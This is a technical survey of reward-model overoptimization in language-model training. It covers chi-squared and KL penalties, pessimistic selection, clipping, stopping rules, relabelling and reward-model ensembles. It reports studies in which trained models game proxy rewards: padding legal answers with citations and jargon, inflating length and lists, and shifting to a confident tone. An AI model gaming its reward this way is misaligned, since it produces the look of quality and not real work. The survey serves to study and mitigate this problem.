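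Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The average response in training grew from 136 tokens to about 250, close to the limit of 256. Citations per response rose from 0.06 to 0.61, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because most responses no longer contained an answer. The reward was a handmade formula, not a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such errors are in practice.

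A fall below the baseline is also harder to interpret after reinforcement learning. The argument that independent errors cannot push average quality below the baseline assumes that selection always favours higher scores. Practical training algorithms may not work this way, and they can damage a model in ways unrelated to the reward model's errors. Researchers can test the reward model on the outputs that training reaches by drawing a new pool from the partly trained policy, labelling it and measuring the tail excess again, with that policy's average quality as the baseline.

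## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimized

Developers who keep a flawed reward model can limit how far the policy moves towards its highest scores by penalizing a stricter divergence than KL, reshaping the scores, drawing fewer samples, or choosing less greedily among them. These methods don't make the reward model more accurate, so how much they help depends on how good the highest-scoring responses are.

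### A bound on the rise in average error

Let L be the new probability of an output divided by its base probability. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over the base policy. If the error X has base-policy mean μ and standard deviation σ, optimization raises its mean by

E[(L − 1)(X − μ)],

where the expectation is over the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

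rise in average error ≤ σ · √χ².

This bound doesn't require error to be independent of quality or light-tailed. It requires only a finite variance.

In the earlier Pareto example, a policy raised the mean error by 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence was about 100,000. Shifting a Gaussian to the same KL divergence gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.35. Since σ is 0.87 in the Pareto example, no policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 0.35 could raise the mean error by more than 0.51.

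If the error has infinite variance, a chi-squared penalty fails in the same way as a KL penalty. Suppose the error X has P(X > t) = t^−1.5, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. Raising the probability of errors above t to c/t increases the mean error by at least about c, while the chi-squared divergence is only about c²/√t, which goes to zero as t grows.

The policy that maximizes E[U] − (β/2) · χ² multiplies each base probability by

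1 + (U − average score)/β,

provided this is never negative. Otherwise, the policy gives the lowest-scoring outputs zero probability and adjusts the constant. The weight grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the earlier example with Pareto error capped at 1,000, the KL-penalized policy with β = 10 put 97% of its probability on the top billionth of outputs. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, those outputs get a probability of about one in 10 million. Average quality rises by 0.1 in both cases.

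When no weight reaches zero, the change in average quality is exactly Cov(U, V)/β. A strict enough chi-squared penalty therefore improves quality whenever scores have a lower limit and correlate positively with quality, even if the error is heavy-tailed and depends on quality. In the earlier three-output example with β = 0.1, raising the bad output's score to 0.94 lowered average quality under a KL penalty to 0.64, below the baseline of 0.743. A chi-squared penalty with the same β gives 0.82.

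A looser chi-squared penalty doesn't prevent the fall. In the 0-or-1 example with Gaussian errors 1.5 times as large for bad answers, the ideal policy gives these results:

| Chi-squared divergence | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 65% |
| 13 | 57% |
| 31 | 50% |
| 82 | 40% |
| 750 | 18% |

Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, when outputs almost never repeat. It also reaches 50% at n = 64, where the divergence is about 31.

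The Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies to quality as well as error, so limiting chi-squared divergence also limits how much quality can improve. If the base policy gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always gives good answers has a KL divergence from it of 6.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 999. Kwa cautioned that such limits suit only a base policy that is already capable.

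### Guarantees from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defined reward hacking relative to the base policy. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true reward is r > 0 over the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. A rise in quality followed by a return to the baseline isn't reward hacking under this definition, so independent error can never cause reward hacking in best-of-n.

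Their main theorem follows from the same inequality. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their base-policy means, and call the results u and v. The difference u − r·v has variance 1 − r². If optimization raises the average of u by Δu and the average of v by Δv, then Δu − r·Δv is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and so

Δv ≥ (Δu − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

If developers know r, they can estimate every term on the right without measuring the new policy's true quality. If the result is positive, quality has improved, whatever the form of the error.

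The condition becomes harder to meet as optimization gets stronger. For best-of-n with Gaussian scores, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the correlation r exceeds 0.42 at n = 4, 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.91 at n = 64. Below these values, quality may still improve, but it could fall for some true reward with that correlation.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considered this worst-case guarantee weak. They searched for the policy that does best against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. For a given policy, they found that the worst case is

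Δv = r·Δu − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (Δu)²).

For best-of-16 with Gaussian scores and r = 0.9, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 from the earlier bound. If score and quality were jointly Gaussian, the actual gain would be 1.59. Both bounds are positive exactly when (Δu)² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ², so the new bound guarantees a larger gain but doesn't extend the guarantee to any more policies.

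### Chi-squared penalties in training

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and language-model training. In the language-model test, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Each figure is the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength, with the standard deviation across runs.

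| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Unpenalized training ended far below the base policy, and either penalty prevented this. Chi-squared's advantage over KL, 0.13, is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared works better. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using true reward, which developers usually can't do.

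In the other environments, what the penalty compared mattered more. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can eventually push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions gave true rewards of about −73,000 to −75,000, no better than the base policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47,600. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts over many steps.

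Occupancy has to be estimated, and Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a second neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that this network was undertrained, so the resulting policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached, where no guarantee applies. Training the network longer reduced those visits in some environments. Liu, Sun and Zheng's own method trains directly for the worst case and, as expected, had better worst-case rewards than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Its true rewards were competitive.

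For language models, developers can calculate L for any sampled output, but an estimate of χ² based on samples can miss rare exploits. In the Pareto example, a policy that produces errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs has a χ² of about 100 million. A sample of 1,000 of its outputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these errors.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied a chi-squared penalty when selecting among sampled answers, without retraining the language model. Their method, inference-time pessimism, has three steps:

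1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1.
3. Go through the responses in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Drawing more responses in best-of-n always optimizes the proxy harder. In pessimistic selection, β sets how strongly the method favours high scores, and a larger N only brings the result closer to the ideal chi-squared-penalized policy. This takes roughly R/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor, where R is the maximum score. Approximating a KL-penalized policy the same way can take about e^(R/β) samples, which is 485 million when R/β is 20.

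Huang and colleagues measured the reward model's inaccuracy by ε, its root-mean-square error over the base policy's responses. They compared each method with a reference policy whose average probability ratio to the base policy is C (equal to 1 + χ²). They proved that any selection method can fall short of the reference policy's quality by at least about ¼ · ε√C in the worst case. Pessimistic selection matches this bound up to a constant factor if β is about ε/√C. Best-of-n's worst-case shortfall grows as ε√n, and even with the best n, it shrinks only as ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves.

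These results hold for both dependent and independent errors, but the right β depends on ε and C, which developers can't calculate from scores alone.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per problem and tuned β for each combination of task and reward model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on grade-school math problems relative to the base policy, the small language model Phi-3-Mini.

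| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

With OASST, best-of-8,192 did worse than a random choice on mathematics problems. Independent error can't cause that, so OASST's errors must depend on quality for at least some of the problems. Gui and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in programming, at a much smaller n. Pessimism removed the loss but barely improved on the base policy. With the two better reward models, pessimism made little difference.

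### Clipping and reshaping scores

Clipping replaces every score above a cap with the cap, so the top outputs tie. This can change what best-of-n selects, whereas a strictly increasing transformation can't. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, then for large n it returns a random output from those that reach the cap. KL-penalized training on clipped scores has the same limit as β goes to zero, so unlimited optimization with either method means selecting outputs at a fixed threshold.

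The effect can be calculated in the 0-or-1 example, where the baseline is 50%.

| Error | Share of good answers in the limit, no clipping | Scores clipped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1, independent | 100% | 87% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, independent | 50% | 74% |
| Gaussian, 1.5 times as large for bad answers | 0% | 63% |

Clipping helps against both kinds of failure if the cap is set where high scores still indicate good answers. If the reward model already scores bad answers higher than good ones below the cap, clipping leaves that ranking unchanged. The failing reward models on programming tasks often ranked wrong programs above right ones, so no cap in the top few percent of scores would have been low enough.

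Clipping also discards real differences in quality above the cap. Suppose a perfect reward model scores outputs whose quality follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 3. Best-of-1,000,000 then selects an output whose quality is about 135 on average. If developers clip the scores at 10, average quality can't exceed 15, however many outputs they draw. This matters for tasks such as research, where the best results may be far more valuable than good ones.

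A smoother option is to pass each score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes Preference As Reward, which subtracts the score of a reference response, applies the sigmoid and averages the results over several references. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, this reward is the estimated probability that the policy's response beats a reference response.

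This greatly reduces the gain from raising an already high score. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward by 0.23, but going from 5 to 6 points raises it by only 0.004. Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, an optimal KL-penalized policy exists at every β, even if the original errors were heavy-tailed. An output with a base probability of one in a billion can receive most of that policy's probability only if β is below about 0.05.

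The sigmoid delays the failure from quality-dependent error but does not prevent it, because the highest-scoring outputs stay the same. In the 0-or-1 example with noisier bad answers and a reference score of 0.5, the ideal policy gives good answers 62% of the time at β = 0.25, 57% at β = 0.05 and 27% at β = 0.01. Without the sigmoid, the share was 0.2% at β = 0.25. Much of the difference arises because the sigmoid keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so the same β produces much milder optimization.

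### Choosing when to stop

Stopping early works against either kind of error, but the harm from stopping too late depends on the kind. In the 0-or-1 example, best-of-1,000 selects a good answer 58% of the time with independent Student-t error, but only 21% of the time when the error is noisier for bad answers.

HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the stopping point using a sample of responses that have both proxy scores and quality labels. It converts the scores to ranks and looks for the n at which the derivative of average quality is zero. Developers need to collect the labels only once, and can get them from a more expensive reward model or a judge model.

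HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). A larger λ favours high scores more strongly. At the best λ, quality and score rank have zero covariance among the responses that soft best-of-n selects. Increasing λ helps below that value because higher-ranked responses are still better on average, but above it they are worse on average.

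Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with an artificial proxy that matched true quality except among its highest scores, where quality fell as the score rose. When the mismatch affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning λ kept quality at its peak in the cases where overoptimization appeared. If the proxy was harmful from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means the reward model is not used.

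HedgeTune assumes that the quality curve has at most one peak or trough. The earlier counterexample had more than one, so a zero derivative may mark a trough or a lower peak. Calculating the whole curve from the labelled sample avoids this problem, though only up to the size of the sample.

In their split-half tests, Gui and colleagues used a more selective rule, limiting n only if the tail excess was negative and otherwise keeping n = 32.

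| Method | Average accuracy gain over best-of-32, all 65 combinations | Gain on the six failing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | 0.0085 | 0.0924 |
| Soft best-of-n based on ranks | 0.0068 | 0.0916 |

Averaged over all 65 combinations, the gain on the six failing ones is 0.0085, so essentially all of the cap's benefit came from those six. The difference between the two methods was not statistically clear. Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron did best at n = 1, so capping n for them means no longer using the reward model for that task.

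### Methods that use only scores

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need labels of true quality, which are often expensive or unavailable. The rule fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores for a problem and treats the one with the higher mean as the distribution of correct answers' scores. If the other Gaussian has the wider spread, the rule calculates the turnover n* from the two means and spreads and stops there.

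In the 0-or-1 example with noisier bad answers, a perfect fit would give n* = 7, close to the true best n of 5. But suppose the labels were swapped, so that the group with the lower mean and wider spread contained the good answers. The scores would be the same, so the rule would still stop at 7. Only 36% of the selected answers would then be good, while continuing to n = 1,000 would raise that share to 79%.

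Independent heavy-tailed error causes another problem for this rule. Correct and incorrect answers then have equally wide score distributions, but two Gaussians may fit the combined scores best when one covers the centre and the other covers the extremes. The fitted groups would no longer correspond to correct and incorrect answers, so n* would have little meaning.

*Best-of-Tails* uses the scores to decide how cautious to be on each prompt. It first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. Then it applies the Hill estimator to the gaps between the top scores and 1, giving an estimate κ. The method chooses among responses with a family of weights governed by

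α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is usually the median κ across prompts. Near α = 1, the weights are exponential, as in KL-penalized training. Near α = 2, they are linear, as in pessimistic selection. A larger κ therefore makes the method more cautious.

In this method, a "heavy tail" means that many responses score near the maximum. The method models the share of responses within a distance g of the maximum as g^(1/κ). At κ = 4, about 32% of responses score above 0.99, and at κ = 0.25, only one in 100 million does. In the theory of independent error, a heavy tail means that a few errors are far larger than the rest.

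The two meanings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose scores follow the Pareto distribution with exponent 3, capped at 1,000 and then divided by 1,000. Among 1,000 responses, even the highest score is typically close to 0.01, so the gaps are all nearly 1 and κ is about 0.002. With κ₀ = 0.1, the value used in one of the experiments, α is about 1.02. The method would therefore treat these scores as light-tailed and use almost the least cautious setting.

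The *Best-of-Tails* experiments covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chat, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, best-of-n often improved and then got worse, while pessimistic selection stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* generally reached higher quality than pessimistic selection and avoided the later decline. These results support adjusting caution for each prompt, but they don't show that κ detects harmful errors. According to the paper, κ is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses or when the scores form several clusters, as they may when some answers are right and others wrong.

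Chi-squared penalties, clipping and smaller samples don't require labels and can limit the loss from bad answers with high scores, but they also limit the gain from good answers. To decide whether to optimize the proxy harder, developers need either labels or a reason to believe that high scores still indicate quality on the task.

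## Reducing the dependence of error on quality

Developers can also fix the reward model itself, and the right fix depends on what causes its errors. The model may rely on a feature, such as length, that correlates with quality only in ordinary answers. Its training data may contain too few excellent answers for it to learn to rank them. It may also make errors that a second reward model trained on the same data would not.

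### Features that stop signalling quality

Suppose answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and quality depends only on length. Let L be the length in hundreds of words, and let quality be V = −(L − 3)², so 300 words is best. Most answers are too short, so the longer of two is usually better. The best straight-line fit to quality is U = 2L plus a constant, and its correlation with quality is 0.94. The error, U − V, equals (L − 2)² plus a constant, so it is smallest at the average length and grows as answers get longer or shorter than that.

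KL-penalized training on this score makes all answers longer. Average quality peaks when the average length reaches 300 words, at a KL divergence of 2 nats. It returns to the baseline at 400 words and 8 nats, then keeps falling. Quality follows the same kind of parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, even though the error has a light tail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in real reward models, where surface features dominate the score once the policy reaches outputs that the training data barely covered.

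*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions, exaggerating the feature while changing little else. Three people compared each exaggerated answer with a plainer one, and four reward models scored both.

In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a higher score from a reward model, but −0.12 with people preferring the answer. The reward models' rankings differed from the majority human preference on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that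 tested vagueness or jargon.

To train these preferences away, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the exaggerated answer loses. The reward models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little or no loss in scores on the RewardBench test. The method needs care because some features do signal quality. People preferred the version with a list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more, so a reward model that always rejected lists would make a new error.

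Another approach separates the reward model's internal features into those that cause quality and those that only correlate with it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that this made scores much less sensitive to length in mathematical answers and to flattery in conversation.

These tests use a fixed set of answers, and a repair that passes them can still fail once a policy optimizes the repaired score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on an 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores, minus a length penalty. They used four random seeds at each penalty strength.

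| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Trivia accuracy stayed at the base policy's level when training omitted the penalty, so the penalty caused the drop. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization shifted from length to a confident tone, which reward models also favour. Shorter answers may also have contributed, because they leave less room for caveats and for working out the facts.

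They also re-tested a published method for removing the relation between score and length. On one set of prompts, it cut the average correlation, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four of the strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within prompts, which the pooled figure doesn't measure.

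Lamparth and colleagues proved that a test on a fixed set of outputs cannot show whether a repair removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected, even if the testers know every output's true quality. Their proof keeps the outputs, scores and quality labels the same and shows that changing only the base policy can change the result of optimization. Developers can distinguish these three outcomes by optimizing one policy on the old score and another on the new one, then comparing the two policies' quality and other features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with all of this evidence.

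### Too few excellent answers to learn from

A base policy rarely writes excellent answers, so annotators rarely compare them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models became less well calibrated at higher scores, and attributes this to a lack of data in that range.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out why errors among the best answers matter most. They measured quality V by rank, from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best, and let the reward model rearrange the ranks. The KL divergence of the ideal KL-penalized policy then depends only on β, and the policy's average quality is

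∫₀¹ V(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du,

where V(u) is the quality of the answer with score u. At β = 0.1, the 10% of answers with the highest scores receive 63% of the probability, and the 10% with the lowest scores receive less than 0.01%.

They compared reward models that reverse the order of the best answers with others that reverse the order of the worst. For example, suppose that one reverses the best 60% and another the worst 60%. Both rank 64% of pairs correctly, and both have a correlation of 0.57 with quality. Their formula gives these averages, where the baseline is 0.5:

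| β | KL divergence in nats | Correct order | Worst 60% reversed | Best 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to rank only the best answers correctly. This conclusion depends on their examples, in which the worst answers never get the highest scores. If bad answers have noisier scores, some of them get the highest scores even when the model ranks the excellent answers perfectly.

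Stronger language models can supply excellent answers, but a reward model may learn to recognize those models' style instead of the answers' quality. In a test on medical questions, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs of answers from the policy's starting model and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A policy trained with the first reward model beat a reference model 26.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a policy trained with the second. Using both sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, unchanged.

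Their alternative is a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that the answer meets. Another language model, GPT-4.1, first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compares the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and revises the rubric to reflect their differences. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

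The table shows the results for medical questions and the rubrics' accuracy on pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model. The "good" answers came from a small Gemini model, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models.

| Answers used to revise the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
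| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy figures count ties as mistakes, so random guessing would not necessarily score 50%. Great pairs improved accuracy mostly on the stronger answers, in line with the theory's recommendation. But the diverse set produced the best policy despite slightly lower accuracy on those answers, so accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain how good the policy is. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench scores are more independent evidence.

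In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on rubrics revised repeatedly with diverse answers declined much later.

### New labels for the optimized policy's outputs

Developers can collect new comparisons between the optimized policy's own outputs and retrain the reward model, instead of using excellent answers from other sources. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* proposed doing this repeatedly, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset.

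The length example shows why this can work and why the old data still matter. Suppose the first round of training overshoots to an average of 400 words. Among these answers, the shorter of two is usually better, so new labels correct the error. But a linear reward model fitted only to the new answers would favour shorter answers at every length. If developers then restarted from the base policy, training would shorten answers that were already too short. A reward model that learns from both sets of comparisons, and can fit a curve, would find the best length in between.

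Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of relabelling. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank with each round, but for most methods the gains were small after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every variant.

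Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only those from the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, since the pooled dataset was four times as large by the last round. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from overoptimization in that round.

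### Averaging several reward models

Reward models that make different mistakes can correct one another. If J reward models have errors with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of the errors has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

The variance falls to σ²/J if the errors are uncorrelated, but if they are correlated it never falls below ρσ², however many models developers add. Averaging also doesn't reduce a systematic error that all the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, when rewards are bounded, the policy trained on the average of unbiased reward models approaches the policy for true quality as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one for the biased average.

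Averaging reward models' scores can help greatly against quality-dependent error that the models do not share. In the 0-or-1 example with Gaussian errors 1.5 times as large for bad answers, the chance that an answer is good peaks at 69%, at a score of 1.8. Averaging five such scores with independent errors raises the peak to 92%, at the same score. The highest scores still belong to bad answers, but such scores are much rarer. Scores above the point where an answer is more likely bad than good occur about once in 125 answers with one reward model and once in 700,000 with five.

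In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in the kind of experiment Gao and colleagues designed. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons, then trained five small reward models on them, varying only the random seed. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for their variance.

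In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's average reward still led to overoptimization, while optimizing the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably.

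In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each by varying the seed again. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

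| Scores used for best-of-n on summaries | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90% |

A larger reward model judged these comparisons. Policies trained on the ensembles with reinforcement learning still produced outputs unlike anything in the preference data. In the data for a helpfulness task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists, but roughly 50% of the policy's responses did after training on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. Policies trained on individual members drifted in similar ways, so the other members did not correct the drift. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data.

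A variance penalty can't find such an error, because it responds only to disagreement. Afrin and Shihab derived how the two are related. For five reward models with an error variance of 1 and no other differences between them:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
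| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The most dangerous ensemble in the table has the least disagreement among its members. Afrin and Shihab estimated an equivalent number of about 1.5 for four real reward models, although noise in the judge that supplied their quality labels would make this estimate too low.

They also bounded the damage from selection. Suppose the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v. On average, leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, the score of the response that best-of-n selects exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·log n), and that response is worse than the best one in the sample by at most twice that amount. With n = 32 and a correlation of 0.5, the first bound is 2.04 for five reward models and 1.86 for infinitely many. Both bounds allow error to depend on quality, but they don't apply to heavy-tailed errors.

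### Averaging heavy-tailed errors

When errors are heavy-tailed and independent across reward models, the average of J errors usually exceeds a high level x only if one of them exceeds about Jx. If the probability that a single error exceeds x is proportional to x^−a, averaging therefore reduces the probability of exceeding x only by a factor of J^(a−1). For five reward models whose errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, averaging makes errors above any high level 25 times rarer. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, averaging five makes errors above 4 more than 10^14 times rarer.

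The median resists a single extreme score much better, because three of the five errors must be large at once.

| Five independent Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom | Chance that the combined error exceeds 10 |
|---|---|
| One error alone | 1 in 940 |
| Average | 1 in 22,000 |
| Median | 1 in 80 million |
| Minimum | less than 1 in 10^14 |

Unlike the median, the minimum rejects a good answer if just one reward model gives it an extremely low score. The variance penalty also resists extremely high scores from a single model. With the weight that Coste and colleagues used, if four models score an answer 0 and the fifth scores it x, the combined score is x/5 − 0.08x², which is negative once x exceeds 2.5. None of these rules helps if every model gives the same answer an enormous score.

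### Errors that do no harm

Removing an error doesn't always improve the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their model, the log-weight of an output changes at a rate equal to

the output's probability × (its score − the policy's current average score).

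An output that scores below the average becomes less probable, and how far below makes little difference to the result. Wrong scores for such outputs are therefore usually harmless, unless the output is actually one of the best. Wrong scores for very improbable outputs also have little effect, because the change is multiplied by the output's probability.

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best output has a quality of 1 but is very rare, a mediocre output has a quality of 0.8 and is common, and all others have a quality of −1. With a perfect reward model, the mediocre output gains probability much faster than the best one. Once it has almost all the probability, its score is close to the average score, so training almost stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a score of −1, the policy moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues proved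 that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. The error does not improve the policy that unlimited training would eventually reach.

They used these ideas to improve the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, by ignoring misrankings when all the rejected outputs score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models using each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Making a reward model more accurate therefore doesn't reliably produce a better policy.

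Heavy tails remain a concern despite the result about improbable outputs. Shang and colleagues assume scores between −1 and 1, and the probability that counts as negligible under their theorem is inversely proportional to the largest error. An output with an error a million times as large would have to be at least a million times rarer to be negligible.

### Inferring the cause from a remedy that works

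A remedy's success is evidence for one explanation only if the remedy would have failed under the other. Most remedies tested so far would help whether errors depend on quality or are independent and heavy-tailed.

| Result | Expected if error depends on quality? | Expected if error is independent and heavy-tailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a feature improves the reward model | Yes | Yes, if the feature is what produces the extreme scores |
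| New labels delay the fall in quality | Yes | Yes, once the labelled outputs include some with extreme scores |
| Averaging reward models helps | Yes, if they don't share the error | Yes, though extreme errors shrink slowly |
| The average does as well as the median or minimum | Yes, if the tails are light | Not if the reward models' extreme errors are separate |
| Quality falls even though scores lie between 0 and 1 | Yes | No, because no score can be enormous |

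As an example of the first row, training the reward model to ignore the word "the" would have removed the heavy-tailed error that Kwa and colleagues attached to that word.

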